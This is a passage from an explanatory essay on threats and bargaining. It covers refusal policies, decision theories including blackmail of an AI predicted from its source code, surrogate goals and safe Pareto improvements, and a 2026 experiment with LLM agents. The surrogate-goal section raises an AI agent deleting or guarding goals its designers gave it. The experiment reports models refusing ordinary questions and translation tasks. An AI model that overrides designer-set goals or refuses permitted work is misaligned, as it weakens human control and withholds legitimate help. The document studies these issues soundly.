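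Alice's threat to harm Bob is now useless. The damage lowers what she has to leave him by $100, but it also lowers the total by $110, so she would extract -$10, which is worse than doing nothing and extracting $0. Since *B* is also 0, Bob pays nothing. The payment would still be zero if she could do $1,000 of damage. In the game with punishment, *A* and *B* are both 4, so each player gets 4.

The ROSE value still compensates people for giving up something they want. If a spiteful Alice would gain $5 by doing the damage, Bob pays her $5 to refrain. Paying $1 to become spiteful would therefore bring her a profit of $4, compared with $51.50 when the disagreement point is an equilibrium.

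The protection depends on how the game represents the threat. So far, Alice has chosen between doing the damage and doing nothing, and Bob's payment has been part of the settlement. Suppose instead that paying $40 is one of Bob's moves in the game, and that Alice can commit to harming him unless he pays. Bob's best response is to pay, which leaves him with -$40. The damage doesn't occur, so the total is still $0 and Alice can extract $40. Bob can extract nothing, and under the ROSE value he pays half of $40, or $20.

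The table shows what Bob pays under each approach. In the last row, the conditional commitment is an addition to Alice's other options.

| | Coco value | Equilibrium as the disagreement point | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harming Bob costs Alice $10** | $45 | $0 | $0 |
| **Harming Bob gains Alice $5** | $52.50 | $52.50 | $5 |
| **Alice can also commit to harming Bob unless he pays $40** | $45 | $0 to $40 | $20 |

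Most threats outside theory fit the last row, since the threatener tells the target how to avoid the harm. Under the ROSE value, increasing the damage alone wouldn't get Alice more than $20, because the payment depends on what she demands. But threatening more damage can let her demand more. With $100 of damage, she could demand $99, and the ROSE value would give her $49.50, slightly more than the coco value does. Diffractor acknowledged that conditional threats can still be profitable.

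The ROSE value also loses some of the coco value's appeal to honest traders. In the flood example, dumping the sandbags gives payoffs of (-10, -100) and giving them to Bob gives (0, 0), the same as harming him and leaving him alone, respectively. Bob therefore pays $45 for the sandbags under the coco value. Under the ROSE value he pays nothing, because Alice would rather give them away than pay the dump. If she can make delivery conditional on a payment of $40, the ROSE value gives her $20, the same as for the conditional threat. Both solutions depend only on the payoffs of the available actions, so neither can deny a threatener a payment without also denying it to a seller with the same payoffs.

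## Policies of refusing to give in

Bob can decide in advance to refuse threats while still dealing with honest sellers. This deters Alice from threatening him if she learns of his decision before she commits to carrying out her threat. Whether it works as a general policy depends on who makes threats and what they know about their targets.

### The argument for refusing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

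1. Threateners make a threat only if they expect to gain by it.
2. Before they make it, they predict how the target would respond.
3. The target can keep to a policy of refusing, even after a threat has made paying the cheaper choice.
4. Threateners will therefore leave alone a target whose policy is to refuse.

If the premises held without exception, the policy would cost Bob nothing because he would never have to use it. It can still save him money if there are some exceptions. Suppose each threat costs him $40 if he pays and $100 if he refuses. Refusing is then better on average if it discourages more than 60 percent of the people who would threaten him if they expected him to pay. If each refusal cost him $1,000, the policy would have to discourage more than 96 percent of them.

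### Threateners who threaten anyway

Some threateners gain from punishing a refusal even if the target never pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives mafia members and school bullies as examples, since they may win respect by carrying out their threats. The essay's guess is that such effects usually work against the threatener, though this is far from clear. If punishing Bob earned Alice $15 worth of respect, she would come out $5 ahead, and his policy of refusing would not deter her.

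A reader of Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argued that a state has a reason to punish people who ignore the threats in its criminal law, because punishing them deters others. One person's refusal to give in doesn't remove that reason, although it might disappear if everyone watching would also refuse.

Other threateners can't tell what Bob would do. Alice profits on average from threatening strangers if more than a fifth of them pay. If she knows only how often strangers pay, she will threaten Bob whatever he has privately decided, and refusing will cost him $100 when paying would have cost $40. To benefit from his policy, Bob has to make it known or belong to a group whose members Alice expects to refuse.

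Some dangers involve no prediction. Another of Samin's readers said that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, but worried that this would give agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin agreed about ordinary boulders, since swerving doesn't cause more of them to roll down the hill. He would not swerve if someone had created the boulder, or turned themselves into one, because they expected people to swerve. As with Alice's acquired spite, this policy requires knowing how the danger came about.

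Alice may also bind herself before she knows anything about Bob. If she has already paid a contractor to do the damage unless Bob pays, his refusal comes too late to influence her. Samin argues that Bob should refuse regardless of who committed first, because giving in to people who have already committed themselves would encourage others to do the same. This may protect Bob from later threateners who know his policy, but he still loses $100 this time.

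### Targets who make mistakes or can't hold out

The policy also requires Bob to recognise a threat. One of Samin's readers pointed out that the policy would have bad results if applied to a bank's warning that it will repossess a house.

Suppose Bob can't distinguish threats from such warnings and refuses every demand for $40 that comes with the prospect of losing $100. If warnings make up more than 40 percent of the demands he would face without this policy, he loses more by refusing than by always paying, even if refusing deters every real threat. If he instead mistakes a threat for a warning, he pays $40 and shows Alice how to disguise her next threat.

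A policy of refusing to give in is hardest to keep when it has just failed to deter a threat. Alice has committed to carrying out hers, so Bob will lose $100 unless he pays her $40. If she thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that he will pay at this point, she gains on average by making the threat.

Refusing may also expose Bob to a harm that would ruin him, which he couldn't make up for by avoiding later threats. He might reasonably prefer a series of small payments to a small chance of ruin, even if refusing would cost him less on average. Threateners who know this have a reason to threaten something much worse than $100 of damage, if they can do so cheaply.

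### Paying just rarely enough

Samin proposes that a target should sometimes give in, but just rarely enough that threatening it is unprofitable.

The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer an even split, but gets nothing from anyone who offers less. Samin takes a better policy from a story by Yudkowsky. If the proposer offers $4 and would keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 an even split would bring. An offer of $1 leaves $9 for the proposer, so the responder accepts it with a probability slightly below 5/9.

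The same calculation works for threats. Let *c* be what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat, *d* the demand and *q* the probability that the target pays. The threatener's average gain is

*qd* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

This is negative if

*q* < *c*/(*c* + *d*).

For Alice, the limit is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2. If Bob pays 19 percent of the time, she loses 50 cents on average by threatening him. The table shows how the limit depends on what the damage would cost her. The last column gives Bob's average loss at the limit if she threatens him anyway.

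| Cost to Alice | Limit on how often Bob pays | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $100.00 |
| $1 | 2.4% | $98.54 |
| **$10** | **20%** | **$88.00** |
| $40 | 50% | $70.00 |
| $500 | 92.6% | $44.44 |

The limit falls to zero as Alice's loss from carrying out the threat falls to zero, because she then gains from even a small chance of payment. When she loses nothing by carrying it out, complete refusal only makes her indifferent between threatening Bob and leaving him alone.

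Samin's own example, a game of Chicken, is much more favourable to the target. The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average. A player who commits to driving straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. If the other player swerves with probability *q*, the threat is unprofitable when 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) < 2. The other player can therefore swerve 97 percent of the time, because a crash would be so bad for the threatener. In the running example, Alice loses little by carrying out the threat, so the policy saves Bob only about $12 compared with always refusing.

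Bob has to adjust his probability of paying to the size of the demand. If he paid 19 percent of the time regardless of how much Alice demanded, she could demand $90 and gain $9 on average. The limit for a $90 demand is 10 percent.

The limit also applies to the whole encounter, not to each request. If Alice could make her demand five times before doing the damage, and Bob had a separate 19 percent chance of paying each time, he would end up paying 65 percent of the time. Samin acknowledged the same difficulty in the ultimatum game. If a proposer first tries to keep $9, succeeds half the time and otherwise falls back on an even split, the proposer averages $7.

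Alice must also be able to predict the odds of the draw but not its result. If she could foresee the result, she would threaten Bob only when he was going to pay.

The greatest practical difficulty is that Bob needs to know Alice's payoffs. If he believes the damage would cost her $10 when it would really cost her $2, paying 19 percent of the time gives her an average profit of about $6. Alice therefore wants him to overestimate her costs, although high costs would normally make her threat less believable. Samin advises refusing outright if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, and otherwise choosing a probability of paying that is low enough that you are certain it doesn't encourage threats.

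Refusing only some of the time is more useful when two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, Alice believed she deserved $55 of $100 and Bob believed he deserved $60, which would leave her $40. If he accepts her demand with a probability just below 40/55 (about 73 percent), she gains nothing by overclaiming, and they lose the $100 about a quarter of the time instead of always. One of Samin's readers doubted that the losses would stay so small in practice, where people's ideas of fairness may differ much more.

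### How decision theories treat a threat already made

Whether Bob always refuses or only sometimes does, he may have to accept $100 of damage when he could pay $40 instead. Decision theorists disagree about whether refusing is still rational once Alice has committed to carrying out her threat and made her demand, if nobody else will ever learn how Bob answers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) briefly defines three decision theories. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the action that would be the best news. Under functional decision theory, it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best effects across every instance of that procedure.

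In functional decision theory, an accurate prediction of Bob's choice depends on his decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they produce the same answer. So when Bob imagines deciding differently, he should imagine that Alice predicted differently too.

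Under the causal theory, Bob pays because he can't undo Alice's commitment and losing $40 is better than losing $100. He also pays under the evidential theory, since he already knows about the threat and paying is better news than refusing. Under the functional theory, he refuses. If he were someone who pays, Alice would threaten him and he would lose $40. If he were someone who refuses, she would have left him alone and he would lose nothing. He also refuses under updateless decision theory, a related proposal, because he follows the policy he would have chosen before he learned of the threat.

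Yudkowsky and Soares use a case they call mechanical blackmail to defend this reasoning even after the threat has arrived, when it looks odd. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

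Causal and evidential agents would pay, so the blackmailer blackmails them. A functional agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the blackmail program against it. If she mistakenly starts the program against 0.09 percent of those who refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The functional agent then refuses even when it knows she has made a mistake and refusing will lose it $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1 percent, refusing would cost more on average than paying, and the agent would pay.

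### XOR blackmail

In a case that Levinstein and Soares call XOR blackmail (*Cheating Death in Damascus*, 2020), someone can extract money from an evidential agent without threatening any harm. "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then works out what the owner would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

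- The house has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she would refuse on receiving the letter.

The letter states this rule. Its writer has already checked for termites and can't affect whether there are any. The writer predicts only how the owner would respond if she received the letter, though she may never get it.

| | Owner who would pay | Owner who would refuse |
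|---|---|---|
| **No termites** | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| **Termites** | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

When the letter arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if she pays, there must be no termites, and if she refuses, there must be termites. Losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would do this even if she understood her own reasoning perfectly and knew that she was going to pay.

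Her willingness to pay affects when she gets the letter, but not how likely she is to have termites. If 10 percent of houses have them, an owner who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000. Levinstein and Soares count the $1,000 payment even when no letter arrives, so the difference in their calculation is $1,000 instead of $900.

Causal and functional agents both refuse, but for different reasons. The causal agent reasons that her choice now can't affect whether the house has termites. The functional agent reasons that a different decision procedure would have changed whether the letter arrived, but not whether the house had termites.

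Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma* objects to calling the case blackmail in the usual sense, because the letter writer didn't put the termites there and refusing doesn't cause any damage. The case therefore counts against the evidential theory but doesn't decide between the causal and functional theories, which disagree about real threats. It also supports the premise that people make demands where they expect to profit. The letter writer can make money by finding evidential agents whose houses have no termites. An owner who would refuse gets a letter only if her house has termites, so for her it is a free warning.

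### The causal reply: commit beforehand

Causal decision theorists can accept that a reputation for refusing is valuable and still think that Bob should pay once the threat has arrived. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar situation again. It seems absurd to him to refuse on the grounds that the blackmailer would probably have avoided a person who refuses, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

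Schwarz argues that whether functional agents do better depends on what we compare. Among people who have already received Alice's threat, those who pay lose $40 and those who refuse lose $100. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. The lifetime comparison matters to an engineer designing an agent, but Schwarz thinks it doesn't show that refusing is rational for someone already facing a threat.

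He also thinks that a causal agent can get the same protection by caring about different things. Suppose Bob is so proud that giving in to a threat would feel as bad to him as losing another $61. Paying would then be as bad as losing $101, so he would rather suffer the $100 of damage. If Alice knows this, she doesn't threaten him, and he loses nothing. A binding commitment to refuse would work the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a causal agent would pay for the chance to make one. Bob would pay up to $40 for it if he were certain that Alice would otherwise threaten him.

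Bob has to make this change before Alice predicts what he will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case, called retro blackmail, in which that is impossible. The blackmailer predicts the behaviour of an AI system from its original source code, so modifying the code now can't influence the prediction. A causal agent therefore sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse, but a functional agent does, because its original version would have considered the same question and reached the same conclusion.

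Committing beforehand is therefore enough if Bob can foresee the threat and change himself in time, but not if Alice's prediction rests on what he was like before he changed. Schwarz admits his causal agent would still do badly in some puzzles about predictors, but thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to become more common, because computer programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict.

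The functional theory has its own unsolved problem. It requires Bob to imagine his decision procedure giving a different answer. If that procedure is a fixed mathematical function, he is imagining something impossible, like 2 + 2 equaling 5. The theory lacks a full account of how to reason about such impossibilities, as is acknowledged in both papers defending it.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most people can avoid the problem because they don't know exactly what procedure they use, so they can imagine having a different one. An artificial agent that can read its own source code may have to face the problem. Kocurek, who favours the causal theory, thinks the problem can be solved but that the best solution remains an open question.

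### If Alice ignores Bob's refusal

Bob's policy protects him only if Alice responds to it. She can decide to threaten him regardless of his policy, just as he can decide to refuse regardless of what she does. In the discussion of Samin's post, a commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that the two face much the same decision. Each must choose whether to make their strategy depend on the other's, and each would prefer that the other adapt.

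In the table below, Bob has the additional option of paying only if he knows that Alice would have threatened him regardless. Alice's payoff again comes first.

| | Bob always pays | Bob pays only if Alice would threaten him regardless | Bob always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens only if Bob would pay** | (40, -40) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Alice threatens regardless** | (40, -40) | (40, -40) | (-10, -100) |

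Bob's middle option is at least as good for him as the others, whichever row Alice chooses. But if she expects him to take it, she gains $40 by threatening him regardless of how he will respond. Always refusing removes her reason to do so, but Bob risks losing $100 if she has already decided to threaten him. In one equilibrium, Alice makes no threat because Bob always refuses. In others, Bob pays because she would threaten him regardless. The argument for refusing depends on Alice adapting to Bob, and there is an equally consistent argument for threatening if he adapts to her.

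If both refuse to adapt, Alice loses $10, while Bob loses $60 more than he would by paying. This favours Alice, as it did when each was trying to outlast the other's reputation. But potential targets might cooperate, since each benefits when the others refuse. The commenter mentioned this possibility but thought other differences could favour threateners, and was not convinced that refusal would prevail.

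With the same numbers, the outcome may depend on what most targets and threateners already do. Ignoring refusals is profitable for a threatener if more than 20 percent of targets give in. Always refusing is better for a target than paying if fewer than 40 percent of potential threateners ignore refusals. If nearly all targets refuse, threateners who ignore refusals lose money and have a reason to stop, so targets continue to lose little by refusing. If nearly all targets pay, threateners lose almost nothing by ignoring refusals, and a lone target who refuses may suffer the threatened damage.

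Samin expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid threats and commitment races. One reader asked for a formal version of the decision theory that would imply this, and another reader recalled Yudkowsky describing that as an open problem.

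## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Even with a good policy of refusing threats, Bob still suffers $100 of damage if Alice misjudges him or has already committed to carrying out her threat. Alice gains nothing from the damage itself. She only needs to put pressure on whoever answers her demand. If threatening a harmless act could create the same pressure, Bob would have much less to lose by refusing.

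In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann proposed redirecting threats by changing what the target cares about. A surrogate goal is added to an agent so that threats aim at something its principal, the person it acts for, does not care about. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats comes to care intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. People can't easily change their values like this, so Baumann thought the idea more realistic for advanced AI systems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had already suggested it in unpublished work in 2016.

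### Burning $10 instead of doing damage

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent handle his dealings with Alice. He designs it to treat her burning $10 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $10 to do $100 of damage to his property. Alice can now threaten to burn the money unless the agent pays her $40. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) calls this a surrogate threat and calls the threat to damage Bob's property a default threat.

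| | Alice's payoff | Payoff as the agent counts it | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent pays** | 40 | -40 | -40 |
| **The agent refuses and Alice does the damage** | -10 | -100 | -100 |
| **The agent refuses and Alice burns $10** | -10 | -100 | 0 |

Alice's payoffs are the same in the last two rows, and so are the agent's, so neither has a reason to treat the two threats differently. The agent's critical risk is still 40 percent, and Alice still profits on average if the chance of payment is above 20 percent. If the agent pays half the time, Alice averages $15 with either threat, but Bob's average loss falls from $70 to $20.

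The remaining $20 is what he pays her. Baumann states that a surrogate goal only removes the harm from threats that fail, so the target can still lose money to extortion.

That harm can be large even when nobody makes a mistake. In the earlier example where only Bob knew what the damage would cost him, Alice's best demand was $95, and she did the damage 47.5 percent of the time. If Bob's agent minds the burning as much as he would mind the damage, Alice makes the same demand and the agent refuses just as often. Bob's average loss falls from about $72 to about $50, because refusing no longer costs him anything.

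### Choosing the goal

A badly chosen surrogate goal can cause trouble when nobody is making threats. An agent that hates burning money might spend Bob's savings campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because such spheres almost never occur naturally. Alternatively, the agent could care about the burning only when it is part of a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.

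The surrogate goal also has to be separate from what Bob already cares about. If someone who fears being killed adopts the goal of preventing murder, a death threat targets both goals. Even with separate goals, Alice might threaten to both do the damage and burn the money, to make the threat as large as possible. Baumann suggests a goal that can be violated to any degree, so that a threatener who wants to make a larger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere or, in this case, burn more money.

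Baumann argues that Bob's surrogate goal should make threatening him neither more nor less attractive. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish targets for adopting surrogate goals, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal. If it made threats more profitable, Bob would face more of them.

The agent might also want to undo the change. Once it cares about burnt money, it has a reason to protect that concern with another surrogate goal, or to delete it. Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, took this as a reason to think the approach would fail. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, though he admits it isn't clear how best to build this in.

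### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalized Baumann's idea to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that are certain to leave no party worse off, whatever the parties would otherwise have done.

Their main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. The table shows the payoffs if both countries send armies, with Aliceland's first.

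| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | (-3, -3) | (2, 0) |
| **Aliceland gives way** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If they instead sent only their leaders, conflicting demands would lead to a peaceful outcome worth 1 to each. By default neither will disarm, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

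The countries can solve this by each instructing its commission to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth -3. The commission might do so, for example, because its pay depends on the numbers in the table. Each country's instructions apply only if the other has issued matching ones, so neither can exploit the other's disarmament. The commissions then face the same choice as before, but a clash gives each country 1 instead of -3.

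Both countries can accept the new instructions without forecasting what the commissions will do. If the commissions would have gone to war, both countries gain 4, and in every other case the result is the same as before. But the countries' forecasts can stop them from agreeing to share the desert. If each is confident that the other will give way, each expects a payoff of 2 and rejects an even split worth 1.

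This argument assumes two things about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect their choices. Second, they make corresponding choices in games that differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is open to doubt because an option's name or context can make it a focal point. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that any context that influences the players belongs in the description of the game, and they set such cases aside.

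Some safe Pareto improvements require only one player to issue new instructions. Bob's surrogate goal comes close to this, because Alice can keep pursuing her own interests. But it does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, because she can still threaten the damage, so the Center on Long-Term Risk calls surrogate goals an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

If Bob can make binding commitments, he may prefer to commit his agent to refusing all threats. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that Alice may already have committed to resisting tactics that leave her worse off, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or to protect her reputation. A surrogate goal doesn't leave her worse off, so it gives her no such reason to resist. But even if a surrogate goal improves on the default, it may not be Bob's best choice. If a known policy of refusing would deter Alice completely, he would lose nothing, whereas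 he would lose an average of $20 if his agent had a surrogate goal and paid half the time.

### When programs would adopt them

A game can have several safe Pareto improvements that favour different players. If another peaceful arrangement gave Aliceland the desert whenever the leaders clashed, the countries might quarrel over which arrangement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever improvement the others demand, since the player would do no worse than without it.

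DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when players would choose such improvements for themselves. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit, but these beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can make incompatible demands.

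A program that renegotiates starts with a default strategy. If the other program also renegotiates, the first works out what outcome the two defaults would produce together. If both players could do better than that outcome, and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each program follows its default.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players will always be willing to use programs of this kind if they are certain that renegotiation won't be punished. Renegotiation goes unpunished if, when no renegotiation happens, the other program treats a program that can renegotiate just as it would treat that program's default. In that case, adding the ability to renegotiate can't lower a player's expected payoff. The proof also assumes that players choose to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way.

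To resolve disagreement over which improvement to use, each program can announce a set of acceptable outcomes, chosen based on the other program, and a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under a similar assumption about punishment, players are willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change can make one player better off without making the other worse off.

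Suppose Alice's program does the damage unless Bob pays $40, and Bob's program always refuses. The outcome is efficient if Bob pays or if Alice leaves him alone. Across these two outcomes, Alice's worst payoff is $0 and Bob's is -$40, so the result replaces the payoffs from the carried-out threat, (-10, -100), with something at least as good as (0, -40). They could reach exactly (0, -40) if Bob gave $40 to a stranger. Each would then get no more than they would by giving in completely, so this fallback gives neither an obvious reason to bargain harder.

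The example also shows why the assumption about punishment matters. With this fallback, a refusal costs Alice nothing instead of $10, so she gains on average from a threat with even a 1 percent chance of success. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes this problem more generally. If agents expect an improvement to soften conflicts, they may start with higher demands, so the other side will agree to the improvement only if agreeing doesn't encourage such demands.

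A surrogate goal leaves Alice's potential loss at $10, but Bob is similarly tempted to have his agent refuse every surrogate threat, because refusing no longer hurts him. If Alice expects that, she will go back to threatening the damage. The Center's agenda suggests that an agent may need to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever decides what to concede really cares whether the money burns.

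The agenda also lists weaknesses in the 2024 result. The model assumes that players commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. The published procedure also offers the fallback too freely, so it can be exploited, although making the offer conditional appears to solve this. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that letting programs read each other may make aggressive commitments more credible too.

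Later work requires less of the players or gives them more tools. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by observing the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) examined token games, in which players choose between meaningless labels after agreeing on what they will do for each combination of labels. In their example, a game of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver can also concede, but would normally never do so because it gives that driver 0 and the other 8.

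The token game uses this neglected option. If the labels indicate a win for the other driver, the driver with the extra option concedes and the winner pays them 3 of the 8. The winner keeps 5, as before, and the conceding driver gets 3 instead of 1. Similar arrangements raise the payoff for a crash from -9 to -2 and the payoff for both swerving from 3 to 4. Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the drivers' incentives are the same as before.

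Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and larger in randomly generated games. They also found that burning money can make an improvement possible where none existed. If the players can sell an outsider a contract that depends on the labels they choose, improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

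### Surrogate goals in language models

To use these ideas in real negotiations, an agent must respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the original. In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported trying to build such agents from language models, using burnt money as the surrogate.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The default threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model would give in to each threat.

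The models' ordinary behaviour made the test difficult. Some tended never to give in, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that produced more varied responses to real threats and discouraged the models from giving in to pointless ones. The results show whether a method can preserve a given pattern of responses, but not how these models would respond to threats without such prompts.

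The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Three steps:** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat and, in a new context, translates any such threat into the corresponding default threat. It answers the result in a third context.
- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator:** The procedure is the same, but a model with additional training on pairs of threats does the translation.
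- **End-to-end fine-tuning:** Additional training teaches a model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer default ones, without translating them first.

With separate contexts, the model doesn't know that the threat is harmless when it decides whether to give in. If it knew, it might refuse more often because its user had nothing to lose. If detection and translation were perfect, its responses to the two threats would have to match.

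To test for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The table compares the results, with both versions of the three-step method in one row.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Average change in responses when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Much worse than the others | A little over 5 percentage points if the model reasons in writing first, over 10 if it doesn't |
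| **Three steps, with either translator** | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| **End-to-end fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |

The figures for average change are rough conversions from squared differences. The three-step method does better on this measure, as one would expect, because the model responds normally to any message it doesn't classify as a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged and did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. Prompting was unreliable in both respects.

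Prompting also reduced general performance the most. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some standard tests when prompted to adopt a surrogate goal, apparently because it refused to answer more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not drop. In the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that the researchers obtained usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, so the differences between methods may not hold for current models. The more lasting result is that a simple procedure can make a model treat two threats alike without greatly changing its other behaviour. However, the experiment tested only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to switch from threatening with rumours to threatening to burn money, and surrogate goals protect targets only if threateners make that switch.

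### Whether Alice would switch

A surrogate goal redirects Alice's threat only if she believes that the agent minds the burning. Suppose the agent pays half the time when it takes a threat seriously, so that threatening damage brings her $15 on average. Suppose she also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is only pretending to have the surrogate goal and would ignore a threat to burn. Making that threat then gives her a 45 percent chance of payment and an average gain of $12.50, so she does better to threaten the damage.

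Convincing Alice that Bob's agent has a surrogate goal may be hard, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to hide it from anyone who might exploit it. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it or building it into an AI system from the start. A threatener that could accurately simulate the agent could also check for itself. If Alice remains unconvinced, Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate goal, as long as his agent responds to default threats as before.

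Bob can also compensate Alice for her doubt that the surrogate goal is real. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes that the agent treat a surrogate threat like a default threat that would cost the threatener more to carry out. If burning $5 has the same effect on the agent as $100 of damage, Alice averages $15.25 from the surrogate threat despite her 10 percent doubt, so she prefers it to the default threat. But anyone who is sure that the goal is real now profits from a threat if the agent pays more than 11 percent of the time, down from 20 percent. Bob may therefore attract threats he would otherwise have avoided.

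The same difficulty arises if Bob doesn't know what the damage would cost Alice. If it would cost her only $2, she won't choose to burn $10 instead. But if he designs the agent to respond to the burning of $2, threats become cheaper for everyone whose costs are higher. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines this problem for threateners who privately know how a threat would affect their reputation or how third parties would react.

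Even if Alice has no doubts and the costs match exactly, she is indifferent between the two threats and may still threaten damage. Bob can give her a reason to switch by making the agent slightly more resistant to the original threat. If the agent pays 50 percent of the time when she threatens to burn money and 45 percent when she threatens damage, she averages $15 and $12.50 respectively. However, a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, now meets more refusals, which raises Bob's average loss from such a threatener from $70 to $73. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but tested only agents meant to respond equally to both threats.

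Alice is harder to redirect if she is spiteful. If she gains $5 by damaging Bob's property after a refusal, she averages $22.50 from a default threat that succeeds half the time. Burning $10 gives her no such pleasure, so she would switch only if the agent gave in to surrogate threats more than 65 percent of the time, and Bob would then be paying her to give up something she wants. Oesterheld and colleagues exclude this case by defining the default threat as a threat to do something the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing.

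Threats that involve other people may have no obvious harmless equivalent. Suppose Carol owns part of Bob's property and would help him pay to protect it. Burning Alice's money doesn't affect Carol, so it puts less pressure on the two of them than damaging the property would. Baumann describes a similar problem for a family whose members all want one of them to survive. If each adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still affects all of them, while a threat to any one surrogate goal affects only the person who adopted it. They could coordinate on related goals, but each might then prefer a less common goal that attracts fewer threats.

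Some of the target's possible responses to the original threat can also lack an equivalent for the surrogate threat. A business threatened with negative advertising might prepare a positive campaign instead of giving in or simply refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the corresponding response to a threat to burn money would be. In their experiment, the models could only give in or refuse, so every response to one threat had an exact counterpart for the other.

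## Evidence from people, states and AI agents

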